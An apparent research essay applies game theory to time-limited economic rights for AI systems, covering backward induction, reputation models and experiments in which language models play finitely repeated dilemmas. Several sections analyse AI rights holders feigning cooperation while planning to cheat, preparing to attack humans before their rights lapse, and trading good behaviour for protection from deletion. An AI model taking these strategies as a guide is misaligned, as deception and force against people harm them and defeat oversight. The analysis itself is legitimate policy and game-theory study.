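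A customer who owes money to an AI holder gains by waiting. Suppose the debt is $1 million and the holder has an even chance of winning a judgment before its rights lapse. Its claim is worth $500,000 at most, and it should accept any settlement above that. A few months later the chance may have fallen to one in ten, and the customer can settle for a little over $100,000.

Humans could also charge for renewal. A holder with $60 million in savings and $40 million of profitable trade ahead would pay up to $100 million to keep its rights. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) call this post-contractual opportunism, in which one party commits itself and the other takes advantage of its dependence. An AI holder that expected this would save and invest less from the start. The company that owned the system might prefer to let the rights lapse, especially if it would inherit the savings.

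Humans would also be more tempted to confiscate AI holders' property. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies or non-citizen immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, though neither group has full political rights. They argue that governments hold back because such a tax would destroy the trade that made the rights worth granting. This reason weakens as the expiry date approaches. Suppose trade with AI holders is worth $10 billion a year to humans, and AI holders have saved $60 billion. If trade could continue indefinitely, humans would lose more than they gained by seizing the savings. With five years left, they would gain $60 billion and give up $50 billion.

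If the savings were going to pass to humans on the expiry date anyway, humans could wait. Seizing them early would benefit humans only if AI holders would otherwise spend or hide the money. AI holders that expected a seizure would empty their accounts first, and legislators who anticipated this would bring the seizure forward, prompting AI holders to act even sooner.

### The temptation to strike first

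Salib and Goldstein discuss the "Thucydides Trap", named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. A side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has a reason to attack now, because if it waits, it may have to make large concessions or face destruction. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, the side that will be stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength.

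In Salib and Goldstein's account, humans are the side in danger of decline, because AI systems keep improving. They argue that economic rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides better off. An expiry date weakens this argument, because each year the two sides have less future trade to lose. It also creates a second shift in power, this time against AI holders, who might grow stronger for ten years and then, overnight, lose their property, access to the courts and legal protection from destruction.

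The expiry date would give humans a reason to wait, since the law would soon give them much of what they could win by attacking. But waiting would make sense only if they believed AI holders would still be weak enough to submit when the date came. AI holders would have a reason to act before the date, especially those with the most to lose. Humans would realise this, and their fear of an attack could make them want to strike first after all.

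With the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's main model, both sides attack as soon as the rights begin if neither forfeits past earnings. That calculation leaves out preparation, though they note elsewhere that a side that can still strike first benefits from time to plan. With a fixed sunset, AI holders would know how long they had, so the last year or two may be more dangerous than the first day. The danger would be smaller if AI holders lost only the power to make new contracts and kept their existing property and protection from destruction.

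### Can an AI system with no future still trade?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that trade is possible even with an AI system that has no long-term stake in humanity. In this model, a superintelligent system needs zinc, no government can punish it, and it has only one opportunity to take what it wants. The system would steal any large stock of zinc that humans produced, but it cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. Humans therefore produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the system pays in advance.

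Whether the system pays depends on its patience. Trading for the zinc is worth *E* to the system, ignoring humans and doing something else is worth *I*, and a benefit that arrives later keeps a fraction *β* of its value. The system pays if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. For example, if trading is worth 10 and ignoring humans is worth 6, the system pays as long as it values a later delivery at least 60% as much as an immediate one.

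In Thompson's model, humans deliver the zinc because the system would otherwise seize what little they have. That threat doesn't depend on the system's legal rights, so humans would still deliver if those rights expired first.

The expiry date would matter a great deal to the moderately powerful AI holders that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. Suppose one of them is asked to pay in December for zinc due in January, and its rights lapse on New Year's Eve. If it paid, humans could keep both the money and the zinc, because the holder could no longer sue and could not safely use force. It would foresee this and refuse to pay. For such systems, payment in advance works only if delivery is due early enough for a court to enforce it before the rights expire.

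Even with a much stronger system, the model may be too optimistic, because Thompson assumes that humans benefit equally from the advance payment whether or not they produce the zinc. If breaking the promise saves them the cost of production, they will deliver only if the system could seize something worth more than that cost. People who produce just enough to live on have little to seize.

An AI holder could in turn threaten to stop working, since humans cannot confiscate a vaccine it has not designed yet. If it could still refuse to work after its rights lapsed, humans would have a reason to keep paying it even if no law required them to. But the threat would fail if the company could retrain the system or replace it with a more obedient one, as present law allows.

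## When does the unravelling argument fail?

Backward induction works only if several assumptions all hold. Each side must know exactly what the other wants and must care about every gain, however small. The future after the last round must be the same however the players have behaved. Both must know the date and know that the other knows it, and both must keep expecting rational play even after a move that no rational player would make. When theorists have dropped these assumptions one at a time, cooperation has usually become possible again in games like the goods game.

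An attack is a harder case because it ends the game in Salib and Goldstein's main model. The victim has no later round in which to retaliate, and theorems about repeated games do not directly apply.

The difference in scale is clear in the round before the last. In the goods game, cheating an honest partner in that round brings 6 over the two rounds. Waiting until the last round to cheat brings 3 now, then 5 if the partner is still honest and 1 if not, so waiting is better if the partner is more than 50% likely to stay honest. In the attack game, if both sides keep their past earnings, attacking a peaceful partner now brings 5,000. Waiting brings 3, then 5,000 if the partner is still peaceful and 1,000 if it attacks too. Waiting is better only if the partner is more than 99.9% likely to stay peaceful, because another peaceful round adds only 3 and risks 4,000.

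### A small chance of facing an honest reciprocator

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) drops the assumption that each side knows what kind of partner it has. In the goods game, suppose a customer thinks the AI holder is almost certainly an opportunist that wants the highest total it can get, but that there is a small chance, *p*, that it follows tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat holder is honest in the first round and then copies the customer's previous move in each later round, up to and including the last day.

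An opportunist that cheats an honest customer reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player, because a tit-for-tat player never does that. Once the customer knows this, the ordinary backward argument applies, and both sides cheat in every remaining round.

The customer, meanwhile, risks little by trusting the holder at first. It can stay honest until the holder cheats, then cheat in every later round. With an opportunist, it loses one round this way, but with a reciprocator it gains the full value of honest trade. Even if every opportunist cheated from the start, this plan would beat constant cheating in games of at least 7 rounds when *p* is 10%, or at least 52 rounds when *p* is 1%.

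The opportunist can also work this out. A player who copies tit-for-tat never finishes more than 5 points behind its partner, so the opportunist earns nearly as much by imitating as the customer does by trusting. If it cheats, it gets one good round, followed by mutual cheating to the end. It therefore behaves exactly like a reciprocator while many rounds remain. The customer learns nothing from this good behaviour, so *p* doesn't change until the end is near.

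Kreps and colleagues calculate how near. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cheating is worth 0 and mutual honesty 1. In the goods game a lone cheat then gets *a* = 2 and the victim gets *b* = −0.5. Leaving aside equilibria that the players could improve on by switching to another, nobody cheats while more than this many rounds remain:

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*p*)/*p*, which here equals 3 + 6/*p*.

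| Chance that the AI holder is a reciprocator | Longest possible final stretch with cheating | The same, if the two trade daily |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 rounds | nine weeks |
| 1% | 603 rounds | 20 months |
| 0.1% | 6,003 rounds | 16 years |

The formula does not depend on the total number of rounds, so the bad ending need not be longer for rights that last fifty years than for rights that last ten. With *p* at 0.1%, though, the formula guarantees nothing for a ten-year grant. The limits are also loose. Even if the customer were certain of facing a reciprocator, the formula would allow nine rounds with cheating, when only the last would go wrong.

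Even a slight doubt about what the other side knows can sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the customer knows that its partner is an opportunist, but the partner is not sure that the customer knows. The opportunist keeps up the act in the hope of fooling the customer, and the customer pretends to be fooled because it gains more that way. Kreps and colleagues can extend the case with further layers of such doubt. Cooperation lasts until near the end unless the opportunist's nature is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without limit.

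Doubt about an AI holder's motives can prevent unravelling only if it is the right kind of doubt. Suppose customers suspect that the holder would rather deal honestly with an honest partner than cheat one, but everyone knows that the customers are ordinary opportunists. The customers will cheat in the last round, and a holder that likes honest dealing but dislikes being a victim will cheat too, so the unravelling starts as usual. Each side must suspect the other of enjoying honest dealing, and even then cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. A developer who wanted to protect the last years before a fixed expiry date would do better to train a system to reciprocate to the end than to train it to enjoy fair exchange.

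Evolution may also produce reciprocators. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* presents an evolutionary model in which doubt about whether a partner is a reciprocator arises without being assumed. Reputation could deter cheating more strongly among AI holders than among people, because many of the AIs might be copies of one model. If one copy cheated a customer, the customers of every other copy would have a reason to stop trusting theirs.

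Reputation can delay an attack, but it may need a very long game to do so. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humans are committed to peace, and that otherwise they attack in the first round. An AI holder that trades until the last day and then attacks does better than one that attacks at once only if the game has more than 33,001 rounds, or about 90 years of daily trade. In the goods game, the same doubt required only 52 rounds. The holder also still attacks in the end. Ten good years would be worth a few months of bad deliveries before the rights expire, but not a single successful attack in those months.

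The reputation effect predicts laboratory play fairly well, according to Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cleverer players would not by themselves spoil the effect, since both players in the model already reason perfectly, but better inspection could. If an auditor publicly proved that an AI was an opportunist, its customers would lose the doubt that gave them a reason to cooperate, although proof that it was not an opportunist would do a great deal of good.

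### When the ending can go well or badly

A prisoner's dilemma is unusually vulnerable to a known last round because it has only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that many other games need not unravel. Their result is a folk theorem, a theorem showing that repetition makes a wide range of outcomes possible. Under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to those of any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

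The unravelling argument fails mainly when each player has a better and a worse equilibrium in the single round. The players can then agree to end on the better one if everyone has cooperated and on the worse one if anyone has not. The threat is believable because both are equilibria, so nobody has a reason to depart from either in the last round.

In a later synthesis, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) split every repeated game into a run of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can last through the ordinary rounds if the end-game has several equilibria and the gap between good and bad ones is large enough. They treat the other escapes from unravelling as ways of creating such a gap. Doubt about players' types is one example, although they also show that a small chance that a player has stopped caring about the outcome can support bad results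 as easily as good ones.

In the goods game, the gap has to be worth more than 2 points to each player, because a player gains 2 points by cheating an honest partner once. Whether AI rights would have such a gap depends on what follows when they expire.

If a company owns the AI after its economic rights expire, the AI faces the same future whether or not it has been honest. The company could promise to treat well-behaved systems kindly, but it would have no reason to keep that promise if replacing them with more obedient ones were more profitable. A return to the state of nature also offers no reward for good conduct.

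*Basic protection* can do much better if the law makes it depend on conduct. Giving just one side something to lose might even be enough. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) weakened Benoit and Krishna's condition so that only one player needs two different equilibrium payoffs to start with. The threat of the lower payoff can then make that player reward or punish the next.

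Suppose the goods game lasts ten rounds, and an AI holder with a clean record at the end keeps its savings and its protection from deletion, which it values at 10 points. Refusing to serve a customer who has cheated does not spoil the record. Humans have nothing at stake after the date, so in round ten the customer takes delivery and does not pay. The holder delivers anyway, because keeping the goods would gain it 1 point but lose it 10. The customer gets 5 points from this free delivery and would get 1 without it. The holder makes it only for customers who have paid in every earlier round, so a customer who cheats in round nine gains 2 points and then loses 4. Both sides are therefore honest for nine rounds, and the holder accepts a bad deal in the tenth to keep its savings and protection. This depends on humans honouring the protection after the date, when the holder has no more trade to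 withhold.

A new grant of rights would give both sides something to lose, because humans would also miss the trade. But if an AI holder cheats in the last year, humans would hurt themselves by refusing the new grant, so they may be tempted to forgive. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies equilibria that survive this temptation. It finds that as the number of rounds grows without limit, either only one set of payoffs remains or all the remaining ones are efficient, so forgiveness can destroy cooperation but doesn't always. A punishment that doesn't hurt the injured side, such as giving it the cheat's savings, would be easier to carry out.

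The new grant must also have a satisfactory ending. If it will give way to company ownership on a known date, trade under it will unravel, and the prospect of receiving it will be a weak reward for good behaviour under the first grant.

Of all the escapes, making the aftermath depend on conduct holds up best against a decisive attack, but the reward must be very large because the only deterrent is what the winner gives up by attacking. On the last day, attacking a peaceful partner earns 4,997 more than trade, so the peaceful aftermath must be worth more than that to each side. A new grant would be large enough if it provided 1,666 peaceful rounds, or about four and a half years of daily trade. More capable reasoners would see the reward as clearly as the temptation, so they would not undermine this deterrent unless their capability also made the attack more profitable.

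### Ignoring small gains and losing count

In 1980 the economist Roy Radner proposed that players might settle for a plan that is nearly the best available. Benoît and Krishna distinguish two versions of this idea, each with an awkward consequence.

In Radner's version, a player is content if no other plan would raise its average payoff per round by more than some small amount. In the goods game, a player gains 2 points by stopping cooperation one round before its partner. A player who ignores gains of up to 0.01 per remaining round therefore stays honest until about 200 rounds are left. But over a million rounds, the same player would ignore a total gain of 10,000 points.

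The other version limits the total number of points a player will ignore. Someone who will ignore 2 points can stay honest to the last round. By then, however, 2 points are no longer trivial, because they are two-thirds of what honesty earns in the only round left.

Neither version works when a side can attack. For the extra 4,997 from attacking to average less than 0.01 per round, a side would need almost 500,000 rounds ahead of it, which is more than 1,300 years of daily trade. To ignore the total gain instead, it would have to ignore 1,666 times the value of a day's trade.

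I don't expect very capable AI holders to show this kind of tolerance, even for small cheats, at least if nobody trained them to have it. A person may not bother to cheat a supplier out of the last invoice, but a system that handles a million contracts could cheat on all of them on the same day.

The argument can also fail when players have limited memory. A machine needs at least a hundred internal states to be honest for 99 rounds and cheat in the hundredth, because it has to tell the last round from the others, while tit-for-tat needs only two. If the machines are too small to count to the end, none of them can wait until the last round to cheat, so the unravelling can't begin. In 1985, the game theorist Abraham Neyman used bounded complexity to justify cooperation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work in which frequently cooperative strategies are equilibria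 among players with limited computing ability.

An AI holder would have no difficulty tracking how many rounds remain. Ten years of daily rounds need about 3,650 states, which fit into 12 bits of memory, and the holder could also read the expiry date in the statute. Its customers could do the same. Remembering a plan to attack on a given day would be no harder than counting the rounds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Nash anticipated all three ideas (doubt about the partner, indifference to small gains and limited computation) in half a page of remarks. The entry adds that all three also permit equilibria with very little cooperation, and that they explain cooperation by something the players lack. The second point is a concern if one of the players will keep improving.

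### A date that is not common knowledge

Two players can both know that a game will end, and know that the other knows, yet have no last round from which to reason backwards. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) uses a simple design to create this situation. The experimenters tell one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, without saying which is which. A player who hears 20 knows that the partner has heard 15 or 25. A partner who had heard 25 would think the first player might have heard 30, and someone who had heard 30 would have to consider 35. This chain has no end, so the players never have common knowledge of an upper limit on the number of rounds. Mutual cooperation until the second-last round then becomes an equilibrium, alongside constant defection.

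Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that cooperation can survive in a long game with very little uncertainty about the number of rounds. The players may always know the number to within a fixed margin, which is one round either way in an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. With probability 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is small, they know the number exactly and know that they know it, through a number of layers equal to *ε* times the length of the game. For ten years of daily trade and an *ε* of 1%, that would be about 36 layers. The true length also differs from its average by an extremely small amount. Cooperation can still survive because unravelling is certain in a long game only when the number of rounds is common knowledge, with no limit on the layers.

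*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) shows the effect in a setting closer to business. In each round, two partners choose whether to work. Working lowers a partner's own payoff by *P* and raises the other's by a larger amount, *R*. Each partner privately knows when they will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one does.

A partner with two rounds left will shirk in the last round but still has a reason to work in the one before, because the other partner probably expects to stay longer and so will work in the next round if this one goes well. If the partners' leaving dates are independent, this plan is an equilibrium whenever the chance that neither leaves in a given round is at least *P*/*R*. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, for instance, that chance must be at least a half.

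If the dates are linked, the plan can fail, because a partner who is about to leave must suspect that the other is leaving too. With the same payoffs, it fails once the chance that both have the same date reaches one in three. But Salmi proves that more complicated plans can sustain cooperation unless the dates are certain to match, provided the risk of leaving in any one round is low enough. In these plans, each partner begins to shirk with some probability as its own date approaches, so each further round of work is evidence that a partner is not about to leave. None of these plans would work if the partners could see each other's dates.

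Salmi suggests that organisations facing a break-up may want to inform people privately. A legislature cannot do that with a statute, because everyone can read that the rights end on the last day of 2036 and knows that everyone else can read it too.

Secret end dates before the sunset would not prevent unravelling either. An AI company might plan to retire a model in 2034 without the model's customers or rivals knowing when its trade would end. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Gregory Kavka, later formalised by John Carroll, that backward induction needs only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds. A fixed sunset creates such a limit by law, whereas Salmi's model has none.

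Strong reasoners can still benefit from this escape, since Salmi's partners are fully rational. Better communication would weaken it, because two AI systems that told each other their private dates could make them common knowledge. The escape offers little protection from an attack, because a side unsure whether the other's date had come would still need to be more than 99.9% confident of one more peaceful round to hold off attacking. A small uncertainty about dates could as easily lower that confidence as raise it.

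### Is it rational to reason backwards at all?

Some philosophers reject the argument even when everyone is fully rational at the start and knows the date and the payoffs. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, illustrate their objection with a short centipede game, in which two players, Ann and Bob, take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Ann moves first.

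| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann passes, Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Both pass, Ann stops at her second turn | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 5 |

Ann would stop at her second turn, since 4 is more than 3. Bob would foresee this and stop before her, taking 3 instead of 2. Ann foresees that, so she stops at her first turn.

Now suppose Ann passes, even though the argument implies that passing is irrational. Bob then has to judge how likely she is to pass again. If he thinks the chance is at least one in three, he does better to pass too. And if Ann thinks there is at least a one in three chance that Bob will respond by passing, she does better to pass in the first place.

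Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, apply this point to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As Asheim and Brunnschweiler summarise them, a player might cooperate early to signal a willingness to keep cooperating, and the partner might respond with tit-for-tat for a while. Their strongest point is that the backward argument requires each player to expect defection in the next round even after fifty rounds of unbroken cooperation, based on a belief about rationality that those rounds have contradicted.

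Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, a game in which they move in turn, seeing all earlier moves, ends as backward induction predicts. Critics focused on his assumption that players would act rationally even at points they knew the game would never reach. Binmore maintains that rational players need not stick to their backward-induction plans once somebody has departed from them.

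Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answers with a proof that avoids the disputed assumption. The proof starts from the premise that everyone knows at the start that all the players will choose rationally whenever they actually move. If the latest turn reached in any game consistent with this premise were Ann's fifth, Bob, who moved just before, would have known that play would go no further than that turn. He would have done better to stop the game himself, so passing was irrational, which contradicts the premise. The same contradiction arises for every turn except the first, so the game must end there. The proof considers only moves that are actually made, so it does not depend on what players would think after an impossible move.

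I think both sides are right about different things. Aumann shows what follows if rationality is common knowledge, and Pettit and Sugden show why players may be unable to keep that knowledge. Aumann stresses that by knowledge he means absolute certainty, and that even a belief with probability 1 is not enough. Sobel's *Backward-Induction Arguments* reaches a similar position. It restores the argument for ideal players by assuming that their rationality holds under suppositions about what they would do, but accepts that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players.

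The unravelling argument can fail because players doubt each other's reasoning, even if they have no doubts about each other's motives. In *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness*, each player thinks there is a small chance that others will reach a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, this is enough to overturn the prediction that nobody cooperates. Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of being free of error.

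More capable AI holders would make fewer mistakes and could perhaps check one another's reasoning, but they would still be trading with people. Even an AI holder that never made a mistake could doubt whether its customers had followed the unravelling argument back through ten years of daily rounds, and that doubt might be enough to keep small-scale trade honest.

Signals of goodwill also work only if someone remembers them and expects similar behaviour later. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show this by giving Ann's second turn to a third player with the same payoffs. If Bob regards the two as independent, he learns nothing about what the newcomer will do from Ann's decision to pass, and backward induction holds again. Customers of a company that replaced its model every year would be in Bob's position, since they might learn little about the 2036 model from the 2030 model's good record. AIs would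 be in the same position if the legislature's members had all changed since it granted the rights.

The philosophical objection is weakest for attacks. As in the centipede, the move that backward induction recommends in the attack game ends the game. Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, accepts that backward reasoning in general needs questionable assumptions about what players would go on believing, but defends it for games of this type. Sending a signal also risks a far larger loss in the attack game. In the centipede, Ann needs a one in three chance of a good response before she passes, and she loses 1 point if Bob stops. In the attack game, a side that trades in the hope of peace but is attacked loses the 1,000 it could have had by fighting.

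## Do people and AI models defect in the last round?

Experiments can show whether doubts about a partner's motives or reasoning keep players cooperating as a known final round approaches. Economists have run such experiments on people since 1950, and researchers now test AI language models in the same games.

Many human and AI players defect in the last round, but few reason backward from it to conclude that they should defect from the first round. Deciding what to do in the last round takes much less reasoning than deciding what to do in earlier ones.

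### People who know the number of rounds

Reinhard Selten, who had set out the chain-store paradox, later tested backward induction in the laboratory. *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986) reports an experiment in which 35 people each played 25 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds. The players were anonymous and changed partners after every game, so they could learn how games tend to end but could not punish a partner for an earlier game. Under backward induction, players should defect in all 250 rounds. But experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of each game.

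Experience also affected when cooperation broke down, but experiments found effects in opposite directions. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) point out that in Selten and Stoecker's experiment, the round after which both players defected moved earlier with practice, as if people were slowly learning to reason backwards. Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection moved later. To investigate this difference, Embrey and colleagues looked for all earlier experiments of this kind, found seven that met their criteria, and reanalysed the data from five.

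Both results can be true, because an average can combine two kinds of learning. Suppose that among beginners, half the pairs defect from round 1 and the other half cooperate until somebody defects in round 10, so the average first defection comes in round 5.5. With practice, the suspicious pairs learn to cooperate, but everyone also learns to defect before round 10, and the first defection in every pair now comes in round 8. The average has moved from round 5.5 to round 8, although the pairs that cooperated from the start now see a defection two rounds earlier.

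This matters for AI rights because the two sides would gain experience at very different rates. A legislature that granted rights for ten years at a time would see them expire once a decade. An AI rights holder working on short contracts might see thousands of contracts end in that time, and could learn from each how close to the end it can safely stay honest.

Between 10% and 20% of people typically still cooperate in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

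Cooperation declines more slowly in groups. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human data from a version with four players, ten rounds and 20 tokens per player in each round. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group gains 0.6. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then cut back by about 0.9 tokens a round, to about 3 tokens in the last round.

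When people can pay to punish each other after seeing the contributions, they put about 15 tokens into the pot in the last round. They evidently expect others to punish, although strict theory predicts that the option to punish will have no effect, because punishing someone after the last round costs money and brings no later benefit. A penalty that comes after the final choice can therefore keep people cooperating until a known end, if they believe somebody will impose it.

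### Ten rounds with 25 models

Affonso gave a similar test to 25 language models from seven developers. The prompt includes the payoffs, the total number of rounds, the current round, and every previous move by both players. It uses neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect". One of the prisoner's dilemmas has the same payoffs as the goods game.

The table gives the percentage of games in which selected models cooperated in a given round. It pools prisoner's dilemmas with public goods games and other social dilemmas.

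| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56 | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 56 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 59 | 59 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 61 | 32 | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 47 | 1 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 54 | 0 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 30 | 0 | 56 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 1 | 1 | 378 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten, the final round, so its behavior didn't visibly change as the end approached. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. With samples of this size, the true last-round rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 68% for Opus 4.6 and up to 6% for Gemini 3 Pro, so chance alone can't explain the gap between them. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, hardly cooperated in any round.

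No model in the table started out cooperative and then unravelled completely. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 behaved much like experienced people, but their cooperation dropped even more sharply at the end.

### Why 57% understates the cooperation

Affonso tested the nine most expensive models, including every Claude Opus and Sonnet model in the table, only against simple scripts, so Claude Opus 4.6's 57% is not its chance of being honest with an honest partner. The prisoner's dilemmas used 13 scripts. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and others follow rules such as tit-for-tat. A model that responds sensibly to this mixture will often defect, whatever its approach to the last round.

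Opus 4.6 responded strongly to its opponent's previous move. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in round ten if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. That share is plausible for this set of scripts, so the fall in cooperation from 100% to 57% may have little to do with the approaching end of the game.

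Affonso's results for individual scripts support the same conclusion. Against the script that always cooperates, the leading Claude models cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, including the last.

Opus 4.6 therefore looks very much like the honest reciprocator in the model by Kreps and colleagues, which copies its partner's last move even on the final day. Under the model's formula, if customers thought an AI holder built on Opus 4.6 was 90% likely to be a reciprocator, cheating in the goods game could occur only in the last nine rounds. If they thought it was 10% likely, cheating could occur in the last 63.

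A selfish customer who knew that the holder's good character would keep it cooperating in the last round would be honest for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, ending with 32 points to the holder's 27. Affonso writes that only this kind of cooperation is "robust to endgame exploitation". That is true for the model's partners, whom it won't cheat at the end, but the model itself is easy to exploit.

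### Did Gemini reason backwards?

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues describe, in which an opportunist behaves well for as long as a good reputation is useful. A simpler explanation also fits, because cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the most profitable plan against a tit-for-tat script in the goods game.

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Points over ten rounds |
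|---|---|
| Never cheat | 30 |
| Cheat only in round 10 | 32 |
| Cheat from round 9 | 30 |
| Always cheat | 14 |

Gemini 3 Pro's opponent was a script with no beliefs to influence, so the model only had to recognise that the script reciprocated cooperation and that round ten was the last. GPT-5 Nano came closest to the strategy implied by backward induction, which earns less than half as much against tit-for-tat as Gemini's strategy.

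Scripted opponents also can't anticipate a last-round defection and defect a round earlier in response, so unravelling can't begin. Testing whether it would requires models to play one another. Affonso ran such games with 16 mostly cheaper models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated moderately until the last round, when its cooperation dropped sharply. Playing against opponents that could in principle anticipate this did not make it defect much earlier.

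In these games, though, the prompt contained no record of earlier games. Selten and Stoecker's players needed practice over many games before cooperation began to break down earlier in each game. An AI holder that remembered its past contracts, or whose successors learned from them, would get that practice too.

Customers could use published results like these to judge an AI holder's motives. They would refuse to deal on the last day with a holder built on Gemini 3 Pro, but would have good evidence that one built on Opus 4.6 would stay honest.

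### Fixed endings compared with dice

If a known end causes defection, models should cooperate more when the end is uncertain. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested this by repeating a human experiment with six language models. In some games they told the players how many rounds there would be. In others they told them the probability of another round and rolled a simulated die to determine whether play continued. They matched the average lengths, so games with a 75% chance of continuing after each round, which last four rounds on average, could be compared with fixed four-round games.

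The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative, averaged over all rounds.

| Player | Fixed: 1 round | Dice: 0% chance of another | Fixed: 4 rounds | Dice: 75% chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 9 | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 31 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 3 | 21 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 | 38 | 100 | 31 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25 | 63 | 41 | 66 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
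| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The models' overall cooperation rate rises from 24% in the fixed four-round games to 38% in the matching dice games, where the end is uncertain. This resembles how people behave, but the two Claude models account for the whole increase. The other four models average 18% with a fixed end and 14% with an uncertain one.

Even the Claude results probably have little to do with uncertainty. A prompt that announces one round describes the same game as a prompt that gives a zero chance of a second round. People treated the two descriptions alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time under one and 100% under the other. It was apparently reacting to the language of continuation, even though the game could not continue.

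The models' cooperation rate also barely changed with the chance of another round. In this experiment, a player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 35 points but loses 30 points in every later round if both then defect for good. Cooperating therefore earns more only if the chance of another round is at least 54%. When Zheng and colleagues raised that chance from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rate rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' rate stayed at about 38%.

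Teo found a clearer effect of an uncertain end, but in only one model. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model family, in the four-player public goods game. In one prompt, the game lasted ten rounds. In another, it had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more of its 20 tokens when the end was uncertain, even though that game would last only five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one. The smaller versions showed no such difference.

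Yet when Teo added "This is the final round" to the prompt, the same 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. In the main experiment, which used the fixed ten-round game, average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every model size, while people's contributions fell.

Teo concludes that the model recognises a type of game and recalls a suitable level of cooperation, without working out what its position in the game implies. The prompt may partly explain this. The version that Teo prints describes a ten-round game but lists the results of only two rounds before announcing the last one, so seven rounds are missing. Qwen 2.5 is also much weaker than the models in Affonso's study, and Teo suggests that last-round defection may appear only in more capable models.

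The option to punish makes people contribute much more, but these models contributed slightly less (by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens) in the last round when punishment was available. A designer who plans to enforce AI holders' promises with a penalty after the last day should not assume that models will respond as people do.

### Models under orders to be selfish

Teo used a neutral prompt to compare fixed and uncertain endings, but some prompts in the main experiment told the models to maximise their own earnings. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that "Other agents' welfare carries no intrinsic weight".

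The main game pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can accept a loss to give the recipient a larger benefit. The two then switch roles and meet new partners, and no pair meets twice. A donor therefore gains from generosity only if other agents hear about it. In half of the experiments, Zhu and colleagues let recipients post public messages, which they call gossip, about how donors had treated them.

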